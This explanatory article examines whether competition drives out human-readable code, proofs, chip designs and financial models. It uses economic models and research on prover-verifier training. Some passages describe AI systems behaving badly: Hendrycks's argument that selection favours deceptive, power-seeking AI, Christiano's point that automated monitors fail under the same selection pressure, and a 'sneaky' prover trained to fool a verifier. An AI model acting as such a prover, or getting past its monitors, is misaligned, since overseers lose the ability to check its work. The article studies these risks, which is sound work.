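# Competitive selection against human-readable code, proofs, chip designs and financial models

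## Readable artifacts and the claim that competition removes them

Competitive selection against human-readable work is a hypothesised process in which programs, proofs, chip designs and financial models that people cannot follow displace readable ones because they run faster, cost less or perform better. The question became practical when machines began to write much of the code, many of the proofs and some of the chip designs that people used to write. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that by the end of 2026 programmers would no longer bother with code because "the AI just creates the binary directly". Others expect code to stay readable because people will still have to debug, audit and reason about it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, sets out both views.

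### Terms

An artifact is a finished piece of technical work that others rely on, such as a program, a proof, a chip layout or a trading model. Its legibility is how well a competent person, given reasonable time, can follow how it works and why it is right. Its auditability is how well an outsider can reconstruct and check what it did, whether or not anyone understands it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, draw the same distinction for AI agents between auditability (whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions) and legibility (whether people can understand them).

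Suppose a trading firm uses a neural network with ten million weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to turn market data into orders. The firm stores every price message that reached the model, the exact version of the model, each output and each order. An examiner can replay a morning's data through the stored version, obtain the same orders and confirm that at 10:14 the model sold 4,000 shares of one company. If the examiner asks why it sold, the firm can only point to the arithmetic. The model is fully auditable but barely legible. A trader who follows a one-line rule and keeps no records has a legible strategy that an examiner can't audit.

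Explainability is a looser term. Bengio and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards institute, uses it for a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and uses "interpretability" for what an output means given the system's purpose. Firms often produce the explanation afterwards, with a separate method. One such method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs, so the trading firm could report that falling volume contributed most to the sale. This post-hoc explanation may be useful, but it may also be wrong, and it doesn't make the model itself easier to follow.

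### From readable to unreadable form

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. A compiler parses it, translates it through several intermediate languages, picks instructions and storage locations for a particular processor, and emits machine code. In the process, the compiler removes comments, most names and much of the structure that helped people read the source.

A written proof is prose with symbols for specialists, who can fill in the steps the writer skips. To formalize it, a person or a program restates the definitions, theorem and argument in a language such as Lean. Software then expands the result into a complete derivation, which a small program checks step by step. Hardly anyone reads the derivation, but people must still read the formal statement of the theorem, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement, which may not be what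 the mathematician meant.

Designers of digital chips describe the logic at register-transfer level (RTL), in text that looks much like a program and specifies what each storage element holds after each clock tick. Synthesis software turns this text into a list of gates and connections. Other software then places the gates, routes the wires and outputs the layout, the shapes that a factory prints on each layer of the chip. Engineers run separate tools to check that the gates still compute what the RTL describes.

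In finance, no tool translates a readable trading rule into the weights of a neural network. A rule such as "buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average" comes with a reason that a trader can give and a colleague can dispute. A regression with five coefficients is still largely open to such argument, since an economist can dispute the sign and size of each one, but a neural network fitted to thousands of inputs is not. Training searches for weights that would have predicted past returns, without using any rule the firm had before.

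### Derived artifacts and artifacts without a source

Unreadable form is therefore a poor measure of what people have lost. The loss of legibility is clear only when an artifact has no readable source. Almost nobody reads or needs to read the machine code of a C program, because the source exists and the compiler preserves its meaning. Such an artifact is derived, meaning that a trusted tool produced it from a readable source that fixes its behaviour. The neural trading model is source-less, and so is a radio component made by inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the wanted response and an algorithm searches for a metal shape that has it. A formal proof that a program found without starting from a written argument is a mixed case, because it has a readable theorem but no readable explanation of why the theorem is true.

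The GPL, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications, and OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025) repeats that wording. This definition fits trained models badly. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* holds that training data does not equate to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use the data when they modify a model. They often train the existing weights further, so the weights may be the preferred form for modification and still be illegible. The Open Source Initiative requires open weights to come with the code and data information behind them, which helps others build a similar model but does not let them read the existing one.

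Tools also vary in how far they can be trusted. Ordinary compilers contain bugs, some of which produce wrong code without warning. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. But *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies places where errors could still enter, including the formal models of the source and target languages.

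Competition also favoured the readable form in the early history of compilers. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine or assembly language, and that the early systems meant to spare them this work slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer, so there was a strong economic case for a more readable language. But the IBM team believed that FORTRAN's acceptance would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones, and it saw the compiler, not the language, as the real challenge. FORTRAN spread once its compiler could produce efficient machine code.

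In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) argues that language models can continue this history. People would maintain a specification (requirements, contracts, interfaces, tests and performance goals), and an AI agent would generate the low-level program from it whenever needed. The precedent is GeneXus, a commercial code generator whose users maintained a model of their data and business rules and did not read the COBOL or Java it produced. Di Santi had a language model write twenty programs directly from specifications in LLVM IR, a language close to machine code. Ten programs priced orders and ten approved or denied access requests. All twenty passed just over a thousand test cases each.

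The result is encouraging but small. The programs kept no stored data between runs, and ten successes out of ten on a task are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in four. In an earlier trial, a generated low-level routine ran about 74 times as fast as a version in the standard Python interpreter. Di Santi grants that this figure does not settle the question. It does not measure how much speed is lost by keeping code readable, since a programmer can also avoid the interpreter by writing readable C.

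The security company Trail of Bits, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), rejects the comparison of language models to compilers. It argues that a compiler preserves a program's meaning, while a language model's output varies between runs and comes with no guarantees. The article's own example suggests that this variation is not the main problem. Three leading models were given a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three translated it into Python the same way. Python integers can grow without limit, but C leaves the result undefined when the sum exceeds the integer type's maximum. Compilers are usually required to preserve a program's meaning only where that meaning is defined, so the translation is correct by that standard. It is wrong only if the original programmer relied on how a particular compiler handled overflow, and the C code doesn't record whether they did.

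Keles, in an essay on the same comparison, correctly attributes the difference to the gaps that a request in English leaves. Many different programs satisfy the request, so even a model that never made a mistake would have to choose one. An educator quoted in the workshop report *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) made the related point that people write programs because English is ambiguous, and that a machine that understands English does not change that.

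Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what closing the gap would take. In their language the programmer writes only constraints. For the largest element of a non-empty list two suffice: the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it. A language model then writes the code, and must also prove to an automatic verifier that the constraints leave it no choice. If pre(x) stands for the conditions on an input x, and q(x, o) for the constraints that link x to an output o, the model has to prove:

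for all x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

The model must also prove that every permitted input has an output and that its code returns that output. Once the verifier accepts the proofs, the program counts as derived, even though nobody trusts the model that wrote it. Running time remains unconstrained, so a hostile model could still write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs. A bug in the verifier would also invalidate the guarantee.

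A program that a model writes from a paragraph of English and a handful of tests falls well short of this. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that editing only the specification is already standard practice for the skeleton code of web services and for certified embedded code that engineers generate from Simulink models. In both cases, people had reason to trust the generator before they adopted this practice. Some participants in the educators' workshop imagined models that write unreadable programs and decompile them into a human language whenever something breaks. Without a proof that the two versions match, the decompiled text would be a post-hoc explanation.

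### What readers use legibility for

The obvious use of readable artifacts is finding errors. Trail of Bits describes a crash in Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied code. Claude, Anthropic's model, attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output, a fault that failing tests revealed. It took the engineer who had written the function, and knew that its recursion stayed shallow, to find the cause. The user's files included two whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a system that treats such names as identical.

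The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes to it. A post on John D. Cook's blog describes half an hour spent having an agent write a few hundred lines of code, then four hours spent getting it to shorten and simplify them. The post also notes that clear code can help agents, so some legibility may survive even where no person reads the code.

People also read these artifacts to assign responsibility. An investigator can use a log to identify which component sent a faulty order, but needs to know why the component behaved as it did to decide whether the designer, the operator or the data supplier should have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat legibility as a foundation for accountability, and supervisors' guidance to banks on their models is based on a similar assumption.

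Learning is harder to see in a firm's accounts. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classed 31 per cent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code as "Understanding", compared with 17 per cent of their comments on agent-written code. Reviewers evidently read code to understand it as well as to find faults. It is unclear why the share is lower for agent-written code, which may be plainer, or reviewers may see little point in questioning an agent that will not retain the answer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who worked with coding agents understood the resulting programs better when the programs had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. This is a correlation, and stronger programmers may have steered their agents towards shorter code.

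Finally, people who can read an artifact can apply its ideas to new problems. A mathematician can cite a machine-checked lemma without knowing why it holds, but needs to understand the proof to adapt the lemma to a setting where one of its assumptions fails. A trader who knows why a rule worked for wheat can judge whether it should work for copper, while someone who has only a model's weights has to test it on past data and hope the results hold in future.

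A readable specification could take over part of this work. *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes that developers already accept generated code with little or no review, and proposes formal specifications as the only check that scales. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that people review specifications that software recovers from their coding sessions. Either kind of specification might help catch departures from intent and settle who asked for what. But a specification states the required behaviour and not the method, so it is less useful to someone who reads to learn or borrow the method.

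### The claim in testable form

The hypothesis combines three statements, and each can fail while the others hold.

The claim is that unreadable artifacts perform better or cost less than readable ones. A fair test compares them with the best readable artifact for the same job. Readable versions that matched their rivals at equal cost would count against the claim. So would a legibility tax (the performance a system gives up when its output must be easy to check) that shrank towards zero as tools improved. Neglect complicates the measurement. The post on John D. Cook's blog describes code from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.6 as comprehensible at first glance but commonly two to three times longer than necessary. The extra length doesn't improve performance. The code costs less because nobody has yet spent the four hours on it, and the saving may vanish at the next change.

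The claim is that users choose unreadable artifacts because of that advantage. Rising adoption alone is weak evidence, since a vendor's default settings or fashion could also produce it. It would count against the claim if buyers knew of a faster unreadable option and kept paying for the readable one, or if adoption were just as rapid where the unreadable version had no advantage. Backus and the IBM team had a threshold in mind, a halving of speed, and one can ask of any field how large the gain must be before users give up a form they can read. The date Musk gave has almost arrived, and the agents in the post on John D. Cook's blog were still writing Python with ordinary variable names.

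Some of the losses fall on people who did not choose the unreadable artifact. A firm that bears all the losses from its unreadable model has good reason to drop the model if it does badly, and outsiders have little ground to object to one that works well. The case for rules is much stronger if customers, trading counterparties, later maintainers or students bear some of the losses. Accident records showing that adopters covered all the damage would count against this part of the claim. So would evidence that unreadable artifacts fail no more often than readable ones, do no more harm when they fail, and take no longer to repair.

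## Arguments from economics and evolution

The best-known arguments that competition will weaken people's control over technology are about AI systems and human influence in general. In these arguments, legibility is mostly one of several things people lose. Only some of the reasoning applies to programs, proofs, chips and trading models.

### The selection argument in three versions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks concludes that selection will act on AI because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones. By the same test, selection can also act on any program or trading model that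 people copy and modify.

The paper also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let z be an artifact's legibility, Δz the change in legibility from an artifact to its successors, and w the number of successors it leaves. With bars for averages,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection, and it is negative if unreadable artifacts leave more successors than readable ones. The second term measures changes made as each artifact is passed on. It can be negative without any competition, for instance if every hurried edit makes a program a little harder to follow. A fall in the average legibility of code therefore does not by itself show that competition caused it.

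Hendrycks takes direct evidence on legibility from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect, and it had separate components for separate jobs. AlphaZero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, could have beaten Deep Blue easily and also mastered Go. Developers gave up clarity for performance and versatility, and Hendrycks attributes this to competition. But some twenty years of faster hardware and new research separate the two systems, so the example doesn't compare AlphaZero with the best readable program of its day. Deep Blue also searched some 200 million moves a second, so a person could read its rules and still be unable to follow why it chose a particular move.

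Most of the paper concerns traits such as deception and power-seeking, which Hendrycks calls selfish because they help AI systems spread at people's expense, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the paper, also calls AIs selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. It treats the loss of legibility as a harm but gives no reason to expect it. Hendrycks's remark that selection can favour systems that only appear useful is more relevant. If buyers reward explanations they can't check, competition will favour convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

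*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a different mechanism, in which machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful and human reasoning becomes less competitive wherever people can measure success quickly. Trial and error can discover how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her takes understanding. In Christiano's story, institutions end up pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, and states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. The post is mostly about who steers society, but applied to technical work it suggests that legibility will disappear first where success can be measured quickly, as with a program's running time or a financial model's return on past prices, and not where success depends on something like the cost of maintaining a program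 ten years from now.

Christiano put the case about designs most directly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An AI proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of possible designs. If A is the set of all designs, L the readable ones and v(d) the value of design d, then

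max{v(d) : d in L} ≤ max{v(d) : d in A}

This is always true, because a restriction can't improve the best available option. It doesn't determine the size of the difference, which is zero if one of the best designs is readable. It also assumes that people can judge v. If they pick the winner with a noisy test, a search through a larger set is more likely to turn up a design that only scored well by chance.

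In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he expects a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. He adds, in replies to comments on the 2019 post, that recognising the underlying problem would by then require engaging with facts beyond human comprehension. These are forecasts of where the process leads and not independent reasons to think it will occur.

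*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicitly economic argument. It argues that firms that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against firms that hand substantial control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. But competition could reduce oversight without making code less readable, because a firm can save reviewers' time by no longer reading its code. The paper discusses legibility itself in relation to government, describing a possible future in which administrative decisions are too complex for people to review and AI systems write laws for other machines to process.

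Kulveit and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that is more relevant to technical work. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and individuals invest less in learning it. Legibility depends on having competent readers, so a readable program can lose much of its value as those skills decline, even if the code stays the same.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about legibility makes a similar assumption, that unreadable artifacts will keep their advantage long enough to displace the readable ones.

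### When a firm drops legibility

A simple model makes the incentives explicit. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a firm can replace a readable artifact with an unreadable one that does the same job better. The switch pays if

g > pℓ + a

Here g is the yearly gain, p is the yearly chance of a serious failure, and ℓ is the amount that opacity adds to the firm's own loss when a failure happens, perhaps because engineers need longer to find the cause. The last term, a, is an audit charge, meaning any yearly cost that a regulator, insurer or customer imposes on artifacts that outsiders can't check.

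Take a firm with capital of 100, a gain of 3 a year and a failure chance of 1 per cent a year. Opacity adds 50 to the firm's loss in a failure and 400 to the losses of outsiders, such as customers and trading counterparties. With no audit charge, the yearly results are:

firm: 3 − 0.01 × 50 = 2.5

society: 3 − 0.01 × (50 + 400) = −1.5

The firm adopts the unreadable artifact, and society as a whole loses. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on outsiders an externality. This can happen even when everyone is careful and well informed. At these values, the firm gains whenever the chance of failure is below 6 per cent a year, but society gains only when it is below about 0.67 per cent.

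An audit charge above 2.5 a year reverses the firm's choice, but it also gives the firm a reason to spend up to 2.5 a year avoiding the charge, for example by moving the work abroad or supplying an explanation that satisfies only the auditor. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that such restrictions work much less well if some countries decline to adopt them. A flat charge can also do harm. If opacity added only 100 to outsiders' losses, adoption would benefit society by 1.5 a year, but a charge of 2.6 would prevent it.

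Making the firm compensate outsiders seems more precise because the payment rises with the damage, but it wouldn't change the firm's choice here. The firm would have to pay more than 250 of the outsiders' 400, and it has capital of only 100. Even under full liability it can't lose more than that in a failure, so its expected loss is at most 1 a year and the switch is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could solve this problem, because an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge at least 4.5 a year to cover the added losses. But the insurer would first have to estimate the chance of failure for a system that nobody can read.

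### How fast readable firms lose ground

A firm that declines the gain doesn't disappear the next morning. If both kinds of firm reinvest their profits, an advantage of 2.5 on capital of 100 becomes a difference of 2.5 per cent a year in growth. Let R be the combined size of the readable firms and O that of the unreadable ones. With continuous compounding, unreadable firms grow at rate r and readable ones at r − s:

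R(t) = R₀e^((r−s)t) and O(t) = O₀e^(rt)

If x is the readable firms' share of the market, then x/(1 − x) = R/O. Dividing the first expression by the second removes r, and taking logarithms gives

ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] − st

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and it falls in a straight line. At a share of 90 per cent the odds are nine to one and the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.197. At 10 per cent they are −2.197. The fall takes

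t = 2 ln 9 / s ≈ 4.394 / s

With s at 0.025, that is about 176 periods. With s at 0.1, it is about 44.

If each period is a year, 176 periods is a long time for any advantage to last. Hendrycks argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations rather than calendar time, and that AI systems could go through many generations within one human lifetime. But faster generations would shorten the 176 years only if each generation brought its own advantage. If a firm's advantage is 2.5 per cent a year, releasing software every week does not raise it to 2.5 per cent a week.

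Imitation changes the mix of firms faster than differences in growth do. If one in ten of the remaining readable firms switched to unreadable designs each year, the readable share would fall from 90 to 10 per cent in about 21 years, even if all firms grew at the same rate. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy better ones. Most of the change would then happen inside surviving firms, and little of it would show up in bankruptcies.

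The same equation makes early evidence hard to interpret. At a performance difference of 2.5 per cent, the share of readable artifacts takes about 188 periods to fall from 99.9 to 90 per cent, slightly longer than it takes to fall from 90 to 10. If readable artifacts dominate a field for decades, they may be steadily losing share, or nothing may be displacing them. Measuring the performance difference directly is therefore more informative than counting who currently uses what.

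Luck matters too, because firms grow on actual rather than expected profits. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year, about 90 per cent of adopters get through ten years without a failure, and each of them gains 30. These firms would look just as successful even if a failure added 400 to the firm's own loss, in which case adoption would lose a firm 1 a year on average. Hendrycks describes a similar process inside organisations, where people check an AI's output carefully at first and stop checking after months or years without having to correct it.

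### Repair, reuse and sale

The growth difference may change over time, and may not even favour the unreadable firms. Readable work is easier to repair, and a firm that understands its own artifact can adapt it to a new product instead of starting again. A buyer can also inspect it before paying. Suppose that an unreadable program saves 3 a year, as before, but that the market changes every five years and the firm must then spend 15 to rebuild the program, when a readable version could have been adjusted at little cost. Rebuilding costs an average of 3 a year, which cancels the saving. Once the expected failure loss of 0.5 is included, the firm would do better to keep the readable version, even without an audit charge.

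The person who decides may not bear the cost of rebuilding. A manager who leaves after two years has improved the accounts by about 5 and is gone before the rebuilding. An owner who plans to sell bears the cost earlier if the buyer examines the code and lowers the offer.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, finds similar benefits in readable scientific theories, which also let scientists explain results to non-specialists and connect findings across disciplines. Jeannot compares AI-driven research with early industry, in which factory owners gained productivity while the environmental damage from coal and steam was largely ignored. Readable work also affects outsiders, because much of its value goes to people who never paid for it, such as a researcher in another field who borrows the method. A firm will give little weight to that benefit, so the market can produce too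 little readable work even if no accident ever happens.

### Breiman and Rudin on accuracy

These arguments assume that the unreadable artifact performs better, which statisticians and computer scientists have disputed for predictive models since at least 2001. That year, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman contrasted two approaches to modeling data. One, which he thought nearly all statisticians followed, assumes a fairly simple process behind the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the second and held that accuracy generally requires complex methods. He gave decision trees, which a person can follow from question to question, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction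 and an F for interpretability.

Cynthia Rudin replied to this way of thinking in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She builds on Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman took this as a reason to doubt the explanation suggested by any single readable model. Rudin argues that if a problem has many nearly equally accurate models, at least one of them is probably readable.

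Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences, and weaker for photographs or sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Finding the readable model also takes computation and expertise, which may make it harder to produce than an equally accurate unreadable one. Neither author was writing about programs or proofs, where the result has to be correct and a good prediction is not enough.

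Rudin also observes that companies profit from keeping models closed. A vendor can charge for a secret score but would struggle to sell a three-line model that any court could copy. Unreadable artifacts could therefore spread without any performance advantage. Their spread would then look like evidence for the selection argument while undermining its central premise.

### Trust and teaching

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) ask why people value simple, communicable knowledge. Their answer begins with the difficulty of judging competence. A record of past success covers few situations and may conceal weaknesses, so people probe for understanding by asking for the principle or posing an unfamiliar case. This can reduce the need for long track records. In the case of the illustrative firm, a buyer who relied on track records alone would need about 300 system-years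 without a failure to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure chance of 1 per cent a year.

The two philosophers identify four pressures on human understanding. A mental model has to predict well, and it has to be small enough to remember and use. People also need to demonstrate it quickly to earn trust, and to pass it on to students through the narrow channel of speech and writing. Queloz and Beckmann express the resulting balance in a formula from information theory, in which an agent looks for the model M that minimises

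L(D | M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the model's description in bits. L(D | M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data D from the model, so it is small when the model predicts the data well. The weight λ sets how much simplicity counts. Johannes Kepler replaced much of Tycho Brahe's detailed catalogue of planetary positions with three laws that fit on a page and also predict where Venus will be next month. When a system is under pressure only to predict, there is little to keep L(M) small. Queloz and Beckmann expect such systems to develop what they call opaque understanding, and give neural networks and large climate models as examples.

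Some pressure towards simplicity remains even without human readers. A model that is too elaborate can fit accidents in past data as if they were real patterns and then predict badly, a problem known as overfitting. But a model that is simple in this sense need not be readable. Queloz and Beckmann discuss the Sheffer stroke (↑), a logical symbol that means "not both" and can replace all the usual connectives. With it, "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary reasoning becomes much harder to follow.

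For firms, the argument implies that legibility should hold up best where they must convince customers or train staff. However, it explains why human understanding takes the form it does and is not evidence that markets pay for it. The pressure to teach is also stronger than the pressure to win trust. A doctor can win a patient's trust with a short account of a diagnosis, while a medical school has to teach students to make the diagnosis themselves. A firm that needs only trust may get by with a post-hoc explanation. The philosophers add that the usual signs of understanding are reliable because people, at least, find it hard to produce them consistently without understanding. A fluent explanation from a language model may be much weaker evidence of understanding.

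### Machines that read and repair

Most of these defences of legibility assume that people do the repairing, inspecting and learning, but machines may soon do most of it. The AI that wrote a program can be used again to fix it, and one model can gain another's abilities by copying its weights, without being taught.

In the illustrative model, automated repair might cut the loss that opacity adds for the firm from 50 to 10. The firm's net gain would then rise to 2.9 a year, and it would take a larger audit charge to make the firm choose the readable version. Whether society gains depends on whether repair also reduces the loss that opacity adds for outsiders. If that loss stays at 400, perhaps because a trading system does its damage before repair can begin, society still loses 1.1 a year. If faster repair cuts it to 100, society gains 1.9 a year, and a rule that preserved the readable version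 would be a mistake.

Hendrycks sees some promise in neural networks that inspect other networks, since people may never be able to follow the inner workings of a large one themselves. The main objection comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which argues that automated defences against influence-seeking AI systems come under the same selection pressure as the systems they monitor. Less dramatic failures can also follow from selection, as when a firm chooses an automated reviewer because it is cheap and rarely delays a release, and so gets one that finds little. Two models with similar training may also miss the same error. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that people can still navigate law and science on their own. Cheaper machine repair would make that requirement harder to enforce, because firms would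 give up more by complying.

### The quantities that decide the matter

The table shows how much each quantity would have to change to alter the result, with the others held at their values in the illustration.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | The firm keeps the readable version if it is | Society gains from the unreadable version if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain over the best readable rival | 3 | below 0.5 | above 4.5 |
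| Yearly chance of failure | 1% | above 6% | below 0.67% |
| Loss that opacity adds for the firm, per failure | 50 | above 300 | no value is low enough |
| Loss that opacity adds for outsiders, per failure | 400 | no value is high enough | below 250 |
| Yearly audit charge | 0 | above 2.5 | no value changes the result |
| Extra yearly cost of repair, reuse and sale | 0 | above 2.5 | no value changes the result |

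The gain from using an unreadable artifact is the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare it with a readable one on the same task. However, laboratory results may not hold in a working firm. Records exist of what regulators charge in practice, but not of the cost of evasion.

The cost of failures is harder to measure. An accident report can show how long engineers took to find a fault, but not how much of the loss was due to opacity, because that requires a comparison with the same accident in a readable system, which never happened. Opacity may also make failures more frequent, and then the whole cost of each additional failure counts against it. A single survey of adoption can't establish the speed of displacement, which depends on how long any advantage lasts and how readily firms copy one another. Firms have the least reason to record losses borne by outsiders, because without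 liability those losses wouldn't change what firms do, however large they were.

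## Laboratory tests of what models gain by being unreadable

Since 2024, researchers have measured the gain from unreadable output directly, by giving language models the same task with and without requiring the output to be readable. The first results suggested a large gain. Later experiments found a much smaller one, mainly because they compared unreadable output with a stronger readable baseline.

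### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that are rewarded, and at first they rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer. Before this training, contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell right from wrong. They became slower and less accurate as it went on, though a reader with ten minutes might have done better.

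Prover-verifier training adds a reader to this process. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles. The helpful role calls for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
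2. The prover also starts afresh. For each problem it receives a role at random, writes a batch of solutions and earns rewards that depend on the verifier's scores.
3. Solutions from the new prover, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round.

Let v be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. In the version that worked best, the reward was

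v, if v > 0 and the solution suits the role

−v, if v > 0 and the solution does not suit the role

−1, if v ≤ 0

A correct solution that the verifier rates less convincing than average therefore earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. This rewards the prover for writing clearly, but training no longer optimizes for accuracy alone.

The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, and the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. But the model trained only for right answers was still more accurate. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), puts its accuracy at 80 per cent and the helpful prover's at 60 per cent. This difference of 20 percentage points is the experiment's legibility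 tax.

In a small trial that the OpenAI team describes as flawed, contractors found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds of training.

The verifier's size mattered too. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller than that produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the provers trained with it wrote accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor tuning, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier. If so, an automated reviewer as capable as a program's author may do little to keep the program readable.

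### A second model that translates

In the 2024 experiment, the model's working also had to serve as its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that this might exaggerate the accuracy lost to readability, since a second model could rewrite the working for readers. Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver only to get right answers and then freezing it. A translator learned to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which was given the true answer so that it could avoid it, learned to argue for wrong ones.

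| System | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by about one problem in the whole test set. This nearly eliminates the tax on accuracy, but it takes more computation because a second model has to run on every solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the low score in the last row may also have arisen because that model had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof.

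It is still unclear whether people can understand the translations. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured but did not test them on readers, and the models were small and old (the solver was a version of Llama 2, from 2023). A translation also might not describe how the solver found its answer. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where a reader can check the argument, but it would matter more for a trading model, whose forecast has no proof to check.

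The two experiments imply different values for the yearly gain in the illustrative model of the firm. If the only readable rival is a single model trained both to solve problems and to be readable, the unreadable system has a large advantage. If the rival is a solver with a translator attached, the advantage is the cost of running the translator. A firm might still drop the translator to save money, but it would not have to give up readability to get good performance.

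### Why rewards for right answers make prose harder to read

People get feedback on their clarity when listeners ask for clarification or readers give up. Training on human ratings preserves some of this pressure to be clear, because a person has to read an answer to rate it. An automatic grader that compares the final answer with a key applies no such pressure. Two solutions that reach the same answer get the same reward, even if a person can understand only one of them, so the reward doesn't stop the wording from drifting away from readable language.

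Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, created such a situation on a small scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, and charged it for length. The reward was

R = c × f − λn

Here c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if not, f is 1 if the format is right, n is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and λ is the penalty per token. The formula has no term for the reader's effort. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are both correct, but the second scores λ lower because it is one token longer.

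Developers often add a restraint, with strength β, that penalises a model for moving away from its original habits. If two wordings are equally correct and differ by Δ tokens, the best policy under the restraint satisfies

ln(short/long after training) = ln(short/long before training) + λΔ/β

With the experiment's strongest length penalty (λ = 0.1), the restraint at β = 0.04 and a difference of one token, the last term is 2.5. This raises the odds of the shorter wording about twelvefold, so a model that had used both forms equally often would use the short one about 92 per cent of the time. With no restraint, the formula sets no limit on the odds, and the trained models left out the optional "that" in over 98 per cent of cases at every penalty above zero. With neither a penalty nor a restraint, the share of short wordings ended up anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the random start.

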